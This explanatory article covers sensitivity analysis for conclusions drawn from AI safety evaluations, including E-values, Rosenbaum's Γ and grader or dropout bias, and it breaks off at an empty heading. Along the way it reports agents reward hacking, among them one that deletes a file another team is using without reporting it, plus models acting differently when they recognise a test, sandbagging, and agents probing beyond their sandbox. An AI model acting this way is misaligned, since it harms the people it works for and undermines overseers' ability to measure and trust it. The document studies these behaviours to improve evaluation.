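# Formal sensitivity analysis for conclusions drawn from AI safety evaluations

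## What does a safety evaluation assume, and what does sensitivity analysis add?

An AI safety evaluation is a test that a developer, a government institute or an outside firm runs on an AI model to learn whether the model could or would cause serious harm. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. Using test results to make decisions about what happens after release requires assumptions that analysts can only partly check against the test data. Sensitivity analysis is a family of statistical methods for calculating how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Epidemiologists and economists developed most of these methods for studies where they couldn't run experiments. Applications to AI evaluation are still scattered and mostly date from 2025 and 2026.

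Evaluators run three main kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance in biology or hacking, and supports a claim such as "this model gives novices little help in making a weapon". A propensity evaluation measures a model's propensities, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines as tendencies to exhibit particular behaviours. A typical claim is "this agent cheats in fewer than 1% of runs". In red-teaming, people or automated programs try to make the model break its rules. The claim might be "an attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds less than 2% of the time".

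*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) distinguishes two uses of red-teaming. Red-teaming can serve as an existence proof, where one example of bad behaviour is the whole result, or as a measurement, where the result is a success rate that people then compare across systems. An existence proof needs few assumptions, but many are needed to support a success rate or nearly any claim about a propensity.

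### From a test score to a claim about deployment

In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that fools the scoring instead of doing the job. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%.

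Suppose a company concludes from the 0.8% that the agent will cheat in fewer than 1% of the tasks it is given. The company is assuming, first, that the evaluator recorded an outcome for every run. Agent runs crash and time out, and an evaluator who drops those runs has a cheating rate for the finished ones only. Dropping them is harmless if they contain about as much cheating as the rest, but they may well contain more, since an agent that misbehaves by deleting the wrong file, for example, can crash its own run.

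The company has also assumed that the grader is correct. The grader, often another language model, reads the record of each run and decides whether the agent cheated. Successful cheating can be mistaken for honest completion of the task, so missed cases are a more obvious worry here than false alarms.

A safety evaluation also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that evaluators use to draw a behaviour out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe the best-known example, from capability testing. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common kind of memory bug) in a security benchmark. With new scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools), the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several. The model is old,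 but the first result gave no sign that the second was possible. Evaluators can similarly miss a propensity to cheat if the test tasks are too short or too easy to make cheating worthwhile.

Even a well-elicited score applies to deployment only if the model behaves the same there as when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which researchers saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated.

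Finally, the test cases have to represent actual use. Here, twenty-five scenarios stand in for the company's daily work. Apparently minor features of a test can affect the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. In press coverage of the Gray Swan scores, the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) extends the inference further, to higher-stakes settings. That inference may be right, but low-stakes runs alone cannot establish it.

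Researchers who borrow from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, sort such gaps under the heading of validity. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, separate a measurement (15 of 20 olympiad problems correct) from its evaluation (the system is proficient at competition algebra) and from the claim someone finally makes (it reasons like a human). They list five forms of validity:

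- content validity: the test covers the relevant cases
- criterion validity: the score agrees with an accepted standard
- construct validity: the test measures the property it is meant to measure
- external validity: the result holds in other settings
- consequential validity: the evaluation takes account of what follows from its use

Their working rule is that the wider the gap between measurement and claim, the stronger the evidence has to be.

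The scheme is useful partly because it exposes what is missing. When *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applied it to properties such as situational awareness, it had to omit criterion validity because no gold-standard measure of those properties exists. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) proposes a partial substitute, which is to run the test on a "model organism" (a model that researchers have deliberately given the dangerous tendency) and see whether the test detects it. Validity frameworks do not quantify how much a weakness could change a result. A reviewer can write "external validity is limited" under the 0.8% figure whether the weakness could move it to 0.9% or to 20%.

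### Sampling error and bias

The 0.8% has some sampling error, which is uncertainty due to chance, and more runs would reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that 8 of 1,000 independent runs involved cheating. A true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6% could easily produce that result. With 800 cheating runs out of 100,000, the range shrinks to roughly 0.75% to 0.86%.

Bias is error that remains no matter how many runs there are. If the grader misses half of all cheating, 100,000 runs give a very precise estimate of half the true rate. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe an automated judge that favours long answers, with no human labels to correct it. Judging more examples then only makes the biased estimate more precise.

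It is not always obvious which of the two a given amount of testing reduces. NIST's *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency's statistical guide for evaluators, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The same score can estimate either, but with different uncertainty. In Gray Swan's case, more repeats would give a more precise rate for those 25 scenarios but would not show how well they represent other tasks. Suppose, as an extreme example, that the agent cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. Its average rate over the 25 scenarios would be 0.8%. If tasks like that one made up a tenth of the company's work, and the agent never cheated on the rest, its actual rate would be 2%.

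### Cornfield's argument and the terms that grew out of it

The first formal sensitivity analysis was about smoking. In the 1950s, several studies found that smokers were far more likely than non-smokers to develop lung cancer, but nobody could assign people to smoke, and the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues accepted that such a gene might exist and calculated how common it would have to be to explain the link. According to Zhang and Small's *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026), they found that it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

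The algebra is short. Suppose smoking has no effect at all, and the gene raises the risk of cancer from r₀ to r₁. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry it and p₀ the smaller share of non-smokers who do. The risk ratio, the probability of cancer among smokers divided by that among non-smokers, is then

RR = [p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀] / [p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀] ≤ p₁/p₀.

The ratio of the gene's prevalence in smokers to its prevalence in non-smokers can equal the risk ratio only if people without the gene never get the disease. Otherwise it has to be larger. With a risk ratio of nine, a gene carried by a tenth of non-smokers would have to be present in at least nine-tenths of smokers. Cornfield and colleagues thought that implausible. Geneticists eventually found variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer. Zhang and Small report that, at a fixed level of smoking, two copies multiply the odds of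 cancer by about 1.7, so Fisher had a point that such variants might exist but was far off about the size of their effect.

The modern vocabulary generalises this. The estimand is the exact quantity a claim is about. For the company, it is the rate of cheating on its own tasks, not in Gray Swan's scenarios. The estimand is identified if unlimited data of the kind collected, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. A sensitivity parameter sets how far an assumption is allowed to fail. In 1959 it was p₁/p₀. The breakdown value, or tipping point, is the smallest value of this parameter at which the conclusion no longer holds.

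We can illustrate these terms with the published rate of 0.8%. Suppose the company would change its mind at a cheating rate of 2% (an invented threshold), the grader never raises a false alarm, and its true-positive rate, the share of real cheating it catches, is unknown. The observed rate is the true rate multiplied by the true-positive rate. Since 0.8% = 2% × 0.4, the conclusion stands as long as the grader catches more than 40% of cheating, which the company could check by reviewing some transcripts by hand. Missing runs could overturn the conclusion more easily. If every lost run had involved cheating, losing about 1.2% of all runs would be enough to bring the rate to 2%.

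"Sensitivity analysis" often has a looser meaning. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical researchers, uses the term for any check on whether results hold up under other analyses or assumptions. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a pipeline for auditing generative AI, follows that usage and reports how far measured rates move when the auditor changes the judge, the scoring rule or the way of eliciting the behaviour. Rerunning an unchanged set-up moved the rates by only a few points, and the choice that mattered most varied by safety concept. Such checks are useful, but they cover only the settings somebody tried. If every available judge misses the same kind of cheating, swapping judges will not reveal it. A formal sensitivity analysis uses a parameter to represent the failure itself, so it can include failures that no available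 setting reproduces.

A conclusion with a large breakdown value can still be wrong. Zhang and Small cite a 1976 comparison in which 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer, on average, than 1,000 similar patients who did not. Allowing for sampling error, a hidden difference between the groups would have had to add 100 days of survival to explain the gap. But the comparison had not accounted for the stage of the disease, and randomised trials later found no effect. Whether a breakdown value counts as large depends on the biases that could affect the particular study. Better scaffolding raised a capability score for GPT-4 Turbo about fourteenfold, so a conclusion that can withstand an error of that size in such a score could still be wrong.

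### Where confounding matters, and where it does not

Fisher's gene is a classic example of an unmeasured confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the exposure being compared and the outcome. Many classical sensitivity analysis methods exist to deal with such confounders. AI evaluators can avoid confounding more easily than epidemiologists because they can assign prompts, instructions and tools at random and rerun the same model with one line changed. Random assignment makes the condition independent of everything else that might affect the outcome.

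Confounding is also a problem when models are compared on data from ordinary use. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models. If it sends the hard queries to the largest model, that model looks worse in the logs than it is. Users can cause the same problem when they choose a model themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates the output kindly. They prove that, under stated conditions, a small randomised experiment together with replays of each model on stored inputs identifies how good the models are, and the large log only makes the estimate more precise. Incident counts raise a related problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, from reports on automated driving, that fewer logged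 events do not show that a system is safer until someone has established how the events relate to safety.

A randomised experiment can show an effect without showing which part of the treatment caused it. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that an edited prompt can change more than the evaluator intended: a prompt can convey a patient's gender through pronouns or state it explicitly, and a model may react to the wording. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, make the general case with a fictional trial. A court sends some jurors a postcard that threatens fines and others a plain reminder, and turnout is higher among those who got the threat. The cause could be the threat or the longer text, and in the next county the same postcard has no effect. For most safety evaluations, then, the main concerns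 are measurement, selection and transfer to deployment, and sensitivity analysis needs tools suited to them.

| Claim | Assumption that may fail | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users of model A cause fewer incidents than users of model B | The two groups of users are alike in what the logs leave out | E-values, Rosenbaum bounds and robustness values, which measure how strong hidden confounding would have to be |
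| The agent cheats in 0.8% of runs | Lost runs resemble finished ones | Worst-case bounds |
| The agent cheats in 0.8% of runs | The grader labels correctly | Correction with a range of true-positive and true-negative rates |
| The agent will cheat as rarely in deployment | It behaves the same when it recognises a test | A parameter for the rate when it does not recognise one |
| The model cannot do the task | Evaluators drew out nearly its best performance | The elicitation gap that would reach the danger threshold |
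| Novices gain little from the model | People who left the trial resemble those who stayed | Bounds for selective dropout |
| Few attacks succeed | The attacks tried resemble those to come | Bounds on the success of untried attacks |

Few of these tools have a settled form for AI. Frauen and colleagues write that how to adapt sensitivity analysis to the structure of language-model evaluation "remains largely open".

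### Two directions of an overturn

Cornfield and colleagues were defending a finding that smoking was harmful against the view that it had no effect, so the natural reference point was a risk ratio of 1. The same reference point suits some AI results. If more harmful incidents are logged with one model than with another, a critic will say that the models had different users. The breakdown value is then the amount of confounding that would explain the whole excess.

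Most published safety results are reassuring, and a reassuring result is overturned by bias that made the model look safer than it is. The result should therefore be compared with the danger threshold, the level of capability, uplift or misbehaviour at which the decision would change. Suppose that in a trial, novices with access to a model succeed at a laboratory task 1.1 times as often as novices without it, and that the developer would add safeguards at a ratio of 1.5. The developer needs to know whether bias could have turned a true 1.5 into 1.1, which would take an understatement by a factor of about 1.36. Software that measures the distance to zero effect gives the wrong number here, because it measures the bias needed to turn a true 1.0 into 1.1. For a trial that found no difference at all, it gives a distance of zero, however far away the danger threshold is.

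A reassuring conclusion is also harder to defend than an alarming one. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations establish only lower bounds on capability. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right method. They make a limited exception for misuse, where evaluators could in principle clear a model if they were better than any attacker at getting it to do dangerous work, for example because they had a version without safety training. In 2024, though, they thought it extremely likely that evaluators were missing things. They see no such exception for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that its testers never found or underperform on purpose. A staged temptation can expose bad behaviour, but passing one doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well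 elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise states that the worst behaviour a test uncovers is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects to the conclusion some people draw from this, that a clean result is close to worthless. Kaur calculates how far a result should shift belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output would be. When they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the clean run is the weaker evidence. It is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, so it barely helps to distinguish them. The calculation treats the trials as roughly independent, and Kaur lists representative inputs and generalisation beyond the test as separate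 conditions for any claim about deployment. Barnett and Thiergart doubt those conditions. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and their remaining disagreement is largely about how far the conditions can fail before a clean result stops being reassuring.

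## How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Suppose a company's logs show twice as many harmful incidents per user with a new model as with an old one. Users chose their own model, so the two groups may differ in something the logs don't record, such as how much unsupervised work they hand over. The E-value is the best-known measure of how strong such a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the doubling. It is the smallest risk ratio that could produce the whole observed association if it linked the confounder to both the exposure (here, the choice of model) and the outcome (harmful incidents). *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) proposed reporting it routinely in every non-randomised study of cause and effect.

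### From two associations to one number

The derivation needs two risk ratios. RR₁ links the confounder to the exposure: it is the share of the new model's users who delegate unsupervised work, divided by the share of the old model's users who do. RR₂ links the confounder to the outcome: it is the risk of an incident with unsupervised work divided by the risk without it. If the choice of model makes no difference in itself, the formula behind Cornfield's smoking argument gives the risk ratio that the company would see:

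RR = [1 + p₁(RR₂ − 1)] / [1 + p₁(RR₂ − 1)/RR₁],

where p₁ is the share of the new model's users who delegate unsupervised work. The ratio grows with p₁ and is largest when all of them do. At p₁ = 1 it equals

B = RR₁ × RR₂ / (RR₁ + RR₂ − 1).

Suppose delegation is three times as common with the new model and makes an incident four times as likely. Then B = (3 × 4)/(3 + 4 − 1) = 2, so this confounder could account for the whole doubling, but only if all of the new model's users delegated and a third of the old model's users did. If the shares were 60% and 20%, the confounder would produce a ratio of 1.75.

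Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, call B the bounding factor. They prove that the true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by B for any hidden confounder, including one with many levels or a group of confounders. With many levels, RR₂ compares the most and least dangerous of them. As they acknowledge, "without assumptions" applies only to calculating how strong a confounder would have to be. Concluding that the real confounders are weaker than that requires an assumption.

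To get the E-value, set both associations to the same number E and ask when B reaches the observed ratio:

E² / (2E − 1) = RR, so E² − 2RR·E + RR = 0, and E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For RR = 2 this gives 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. For a ratio below 1, the analyst inverts it first.

The E-value is one point on a curve of paired associations that could explain an observed risk ratio. Associations of 3 and 4 also explain a doubling, so a confounder can fall short of 3.41 on one side if it exceeds 3.41 by enough on the other. Both associations must be at least 2, which is Cornfield's original condition. The E-value is much higher than Cornfield's minimum. For a risk ratio of 10.73 between smokers and non-smokers, it is 20.95. A confounder that exceeds the E-value on only one side may still be too weak. In Ding and VanderWeele's example, the observed ratio is 3 and the E-value is 5.45, but associations of 5.5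 and 3.1 produce a bounding factor of only 2.24.

### The distance to a danger threshold

A reassuring result needs the same formula with a different ratio in it. Suppose the company finds only 1.2 times as many incidents with the new model and would restrict it at a ratio of 2 (both numbers are invented). Confounding would now have to hide harm. Unsupervised work would have to be more common among the old model's users, so that their incidents made the new model look good by comparison. To shrink a true 2 to an observed 1.2, the bias has to be a factor of 2/1.2 = 1.67, and

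E = 1.67 + √(1.67 × 0.67) ≈ 2.7.

The ordinary E-value for 1.2, measured against a ratio of 1, is 1.69.

Ding and VanderWeele's formula already covered a shift to any chosen value, but most users have applied it to a shift to no effect. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (Kabata and Imai, 2025) applies the threshold version to medical studies that try to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than the standard one. Researchers in such studies fix a margin in advance, the largest loss they would accept, which corresponds to the danger threshold. In a comparison of kidney transplants from donors with and without HIV, the two groups of 99 recipients had serious complications at the same rate, with a hazard ratio (a ratio of event rates over time) of 1.00 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.38. The E-value for the upper end of that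 interval was 2.78. In a study of delays in treating colon cancer, the corresponding E-value was 1.34, and Kabata and Imai call that study's conclusion fragile.

The kidney result looks strong largely because its margin is a hazard ratio of 3.0. Recalculating with Kabata and Imai's formulas and a margin of 1.5 gives an E-value of about 1.3 for the same data. Kabata and Imai warn that a lax margin inflates the E-value. An AI developer could inflate it in the same way by setting the danger threshold high, so the threshold needs its own justification, preferably written down before the results are known.

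### Confidence limits and odds ratios

A reassuring conclusion has to hold at the upper limit of the confidence interval, because an estimate of 1.2 may be well below the threshold while the upper limit is not. If the interval in the invented example runs from 0.8 to 1.8, the ratio to explain is 2/1.8 = 1.11, and the E-value falls from 2.7 to about 1.5. If the interval runs up to 2.4, the E-value is 1, the lowest possible, because the data are compatible with a true ratio of 2 even without confounding. For an alarming conclusion, the analyst uses the lower limit, and the E-value is 1 if the interval includes a ratio of 1.

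VanderWeele and Ding recommend reporting E-values for both the estimate and the confidence limit closer to no effect. In their main example, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as breastfed babies, with a confidence interval of 1.8 to 8.7. The E-value is 7.3 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower limit. A wide gap between the two suggests that a larger study might help. Kabata and Imai found their widest gap in a comparison of robotic and conventional stomach surgery with only 48 robotic patients, where the E-value was 2.53 for the estimate and 1.02 for the limit. More patients would narrow the interval, but if the estimate stayed the same, the limit's E-value could not rise above 2.53.

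Many analyses report an odds ratio instead of a risk ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. When the event is rare, the two ratios nearly agree, and VanderWeele and Ding put the odds ratio straight into the formula if fewer than about 15% of subjects have the event by the end of follow-up. When the event is common, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio. For example, risks of 60% and 40% give a risk ratio of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 2.25. VanderWeele and Ding then use the square root of the odds ratio, which equals the risk ratio in this example and approximates it well when the risks lie between 20% and 80%. A threshold stated as an odds ratio needs the same conversion. They also give a rougher conversion for continuous scores, but the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that methods of this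 type work best for yes-or-no outcomes.

### A cohort study of AI agents

In November 2026, Jiang and Colditz published *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, an AI study of the kind that E-values were designed for. They followed 200 AI agents as epidemiologists follow nurses or smokers. The agents were built on nine models from five developers, and each was given the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a closed test environment. The exposure was "curiosity", defined as opening a file in the task folder that the task did not require. The outcome was "probing", defined as going beyond the folder, for example by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked. Jiang and Colditz told every agent which files it needed but neither asked it to open the others nor forbade it, because, they argue, an agent instructed to be curious shows only that it is obedient.

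Curiosity occurred in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probing in 18%. Adjusted for the model, the task and how many commands the agent had already run, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high once an agent had been curious in the same task (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). Jiang and Colditz estimate that, if the link is causal, preventing curiosity would prevent about a quarter of probing. In a second cohort, 106 agents worked through 20 tasks each. Agents that had more often checked the data before choosing a method gave fewer wrong or missing answers on the next task (odds ratio 0.82 per standard deviation of checking, 0.67 to 0.98).

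The E-values below are a recalculation from these odds ratios, not published results.

| Association | Conversion to a risk ratio | E-value, estimate | E-value, confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and probing | Square root (probing treated as common) | 2.15 | 1.24 |
| Curiosity and probing | None (probing treated as rare) | 3.33 | 1.37 |
| Checking and wrong answers | Square root, then inverted | 1.44 | 1.11 |

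The first association has two rows because either conversion is defensible. Probing occurred in slightly more than 15% of tasks, but the analysis also accounts for which command the agent had reached, and probing is rarer per command than per task. The choice of conversion affects the result for the estimate but barely changes the result for the limit. With either conversion, a confounder with associations of about 1.2 to 1.4 could make the interval include no effect.

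Getting stuck could be a hidden confounder. An agent that hits an error early in a task may open the spare files and then search outside the folder because it is stuck. Adjusting for the model and the task does not remove this confounder, since two copies of one model can get stuck at different points. Jiang and Colditz accept that they cannot rule out unmeasured confounding. They also suggest limiting which files an agent can open to prevent probing. Researchers could test this measure by removing the spare files for a random half of the agents and comparing how often each group probes. The experiment would not randomize curiosity itself, but it would show whether the measure works.

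Another difficulty is that the E-value depends on how large a difference in exposure is considered. For the result on checking, the E-value is 1.44 for a difference of one standard deviation, but 1.74 for two if the same trend holds, with no new data. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur defend this behaviour in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (2019), arguing that groups further apart in exposure are also likely to be further apart in their confounders, so it should take a larger E-value to reassure anyone.

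### E-values for prompts

Published E-values for language models are rare. One set comes from *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten small and mid-sized models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The models often gave answers that contradicted their own figures for the lengths. The researchers suspected that the models were relying on three cues: the order in which the question named the rivers, how famous each river was, and how closely its name was associated with words like "longest". They built a balanced set of questions in which these cues and the correctness of the model's figures varied independently, then measured how much each cue changed the chance of a right answer.

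Order had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured, with a reported E-value of 3.28. For popularity and word association, Lehmann and colleagues report E-values of about 1.1 to 1.6 and conclude that unmeasured variables could more easily explain these effects. That range does not quite match their risk ratios for popularity, 1.1 to 1.25, which would imply E-values of 1.43 to 1.81.

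The E-value of 3.28 is the largest, but it is less useful because confounding was not a threat to this result. The researchers put every pair to the models in both orders, so any hidden feature of a pair was equally common under both, and an E-value of 1.5 would have been just as reassuring. Confounding is a threat to the popularity result because nobody can assign fame to a river. Pairs in which the longer river is also the more famous may have a larger gap in length, which would make them easier, and the balanced set does not control for the size of the gap. An evaluator who can randomise a cue should report how they did so and use E-values only for cues that can only be observed.

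### The dispute over the E-value

Epidemiologists have argued about the E-value almost since it appeared. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies*, worry that a number anyone can calculate in seconds will replace careful thinking about confounders. Sander Greenland also argued against it in a 2020 commentary. The critics' basic complaint is that the E-value is only the effect size on another scale. Two studies with a risk ratio of 2 both have an E-value of 3.41, even if one adjusted for thirty background variables and the other for none.

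The complaint implies that when confounding inflates the estimate, it inflates the E-value too. *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification* shows this in simulations where the true risk ratio was 1.07 and the analysts could see only one of several confounders. The more biased their estimates were, the larger the E-values became, so a reader who takes a large E-value as a sign that the estimate is sound would be most confident in the most biased estimates. This result is consistent with Ding and VanderWeele's theorem, because the confounders in such a case really are as strong as the E-value indicates.

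VanderWeele, Mathur and Ding (2019) replied to Ioannidis and colleagues in the same issue of the journal with *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value*. In the longer *Technical Considerations*, which followed in April, VanderWeele and colleagues concede that the E-value adds no information to the estimate and its interval, but argue that the change of scale is still useful. Few people can see at a glance how much confounding it would take to explain away a lower limit of 1.12. They compare two imaginary studies that both have a risk ratio of 1.18, with lower limits of 1.04 and 1.12. Most readers would treat the two as similar evidence, yet the E-values for the limits are 1.24 and 1.49. This is a fair defence of reporting the E-value, although it doesn't answer the worry about how people use it.

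A review by Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) supports the critics on that point. It covered 87 papers that presented 516 E-values. Few of the papers concluded that confounding threatened their results, and the E-values in those few were about the same size as in the rest. Researchers seem to have judged the threat from confounding on some basis other than the E-values.

A fixed cut-off would not solve this, and VanderWeele and Ding refuse to set one. What counts as a large risk ratio depends on the outcome and on how many confounders are missing. VanderWeele and colleagues note that known risk factors for suicide have risk ratios of 5 or even 10, while ratios of 2 are much less common for death from all causes. Ioannidis and colleagues object that dozens of weak confounders could add up to a strong one. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that a group of confounders could plausibly reach a ratio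 of 5, but reply that a study missing so many important variables is a poor basis for any causal conclusion.

AI evaluators should be especially wary of judging a confounder's strength by medical standards. According to Kabata and Imai, associations above 3 are rare in medical research after adjustment for measured confounders. In AI the factors can be far stronger. The new scaffolding that Barnett and Thiergart describe raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate about fourteenfold. Suppose that scaffolding affects incidents as strongly and that a company's logs do not record it. A doubling of incidents has an E-value of 3.41, which would seem reassuring in medical research, but with RR₂ = 14, a confounder needs an RR₁ of only 2.17 to explain the doubling. Users of one model would only have to be a little more than twice as likely to use the better scaffolding. To find the right scale for a given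 study, VanderWeele and Ding suggest leaving out each measured variable in turn and seeing how strong a confounder it would have been.

Neither side disputes that the E-value covers confounding alone, so grading errors and lost runs can overturn a result whatever its E-value.

### From a cut-off to a probability

Language models can already calculate E-values. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four of them the details of 11 associations from four medical studies. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced every published E-value, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. (The paper's formula is wrong for ratios below 1 because it omits the inversion, so a ratio of 0.8 gives 1.2 instead of 1.81.) The models agreed less about how to interpret the E-values. On whether confounding could explain a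 result with an E-value of 1.32 in a study of back pain, Claude's answer was "highly likely" and the other three models answered "possibly". DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time, even for an E-value of 4.25.

In *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, Costa (2026) tries to replace such verdicts with a probability, using the same 11 associations. Costa writes Γ for the factor by which confounding inflates the observed risk ratio, which is not the Γ that Rosenbaum uses for matched comparisons. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which states how probable each value of Γ is before seeing the data. Costa's main prior gives an even chance that Γ is below about 1.4, with larger values increasingly improbable. The analyst then combines the prior with the estimate and its standard error to calculate the probability that Γ exceeds the E-value. This probability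 ranges from 0.004, for a link between industrial pollutants and high blood pressure with an E-value of 4.25, to about 0.58, for the weakest of the associations with back pain.

The approach usefully makes analysts state their beliefs about confounding in a form that others can criticise. However, the published probabilities look too low, because Costa compares Γ with the E-value. The E-value is the strength that each of the confounder's two associations needs to explain the observed risk ratio, whereas Γ is the bias that the two associations produce together. The right cut-off for Γ is the risk ratio itself, because a bias of that size is enough to explain it. In the pollutant study, the risk ratio is 2.41 and the E-value is 4.25. A recalculation using Costa's prior alone gives a 0.4% probability that Γ exceeds 4.25, which matches the published result, and a probability of about 8% that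 it exceeds 2.41.

The match between the prior and the published result is unsurprising. As Costa acknowledges, the data cannot separate a true effect from confounding, so the answer depends heavily on the prior. When Costa doubles the width of the prior, the 8% becomes about 38%.

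## How much hidden bias can matched comparisons and regressions withstand?

Calculating an E-value requires only a risk ratio. Evaluators who compare logged sessions or public models usually know more, such as which sessions they paired or how much of the variation in a score their regression explains. Rosenbaum's Γ uses this information for matched pairs, and the robustness value uses it for regressions.

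### Matched pairs and Γ

Suppose a company wants to know whether long-term memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions, makes the agent more likely to break its rules. The company pairs each logged session that used memory with a session that didn't, matching them on the kind of task. Users chose whether to turn memory on, so a hidden confounder may remain, such as how sensitive the work was.

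These numbers are invented. In most pairs, both sessions contain a violation or neither does, and these pairs don't help distinguish the two conditions. In the other 100 pairs, exactly one session contains a violation, and in 65 of them it is the session with memory. If memory had no effect and a coin toss decided which session had it, the probability of 65 or more such pairs would be about 0.2%.

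The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's model replaces the fair coin with a biased one. Two matched units may differ in their odds of exposure by at most a factor Γ. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* sets out, each unit's chance of being the exposed one in its pair then lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). In the worst case, the session that was going to contain a violation anyway always had the higher chance of having memory. The largest possible p-value is therefore

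p(Γ) = Σ C(100, k) × [Γ/(1 + Γ)]ᵏ × [1/(1 + Γ)]¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 65 to 100.

At Γ = 1.29, the coin lands against memory 56.3% of the time and the p-value reaches 5%, so the breakdown value is about 1.29. At Γ = 1.5, the p-value is 18%. If users with riskier work had 29% higher odds of turning memory on than their matched counterparts, the evidence against memory could lose significance at the 5% level.

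Other studies have reached much higher values. *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus* used matched purchase records to study whether people buy what their companions buy, and reports values from 1.43 for a pastry with a breakfast drink to 7.22 for a condiment with lunch. But a high value does not mean a study is free of hidden bias, as the vitamin C comparison showed.

A reassuring result needs a different calculation. Suppose the session with memory had the violation in only 50 of the 100 pairs, and the company would withdraw memory if memory doubled the odds of a violation. If violations are rare and memory does double the odds, hidden bias can at most divide those odds by Γ, so we would still expect the session with memory to have the violation in at least 2/(2 + Γ) of the pairs. At Γ = 1.4 that share is about 59%, and the chance of seeing 50 or fewer such pairs is about 5%.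 The conclusion that memory does not double the odds therefore withstands hidden bias up to a Γ of about 1.4.

### Splitting Γ into two associations

Γ describes only the link between the hidden factor and the exposure. Using Γ alone means assuming the worst case for the link with the outcome, as though the hidden factor determined exactly which session would contain the violation. Amplification replaces Γ with two more realistic associations, one with the exposure and one with the outcome.

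Take a pair in which one session involves sensitive work and the other does not. Let λ be the odds that the sensitive session is the one with memory, and δ the odds that it is the one with the violation. If memory has no effect, memory and the violation fall on the same session either because both fall on the sensitive one (relative weight λδ) or because both fall on the other (weight 1). They fall on different sessions with weight λ + δ. So

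Γ = (λδ + 1)/(λ + δ).

A hidden factor that doubles the odds of memory would have to multiply the odds of a violation by about 2.2 to produce a bias of Γ = 1.29. A factor that triples the odds of memory would have to multiply the odds of a violation by only about 1.7. If the factor multiplies both odds by the same amount, that amount must be about 2.1. The company can compare these numbers with what it knows about its users more easily than it can 1.29 alone.

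### What a larger sample can and cannot do

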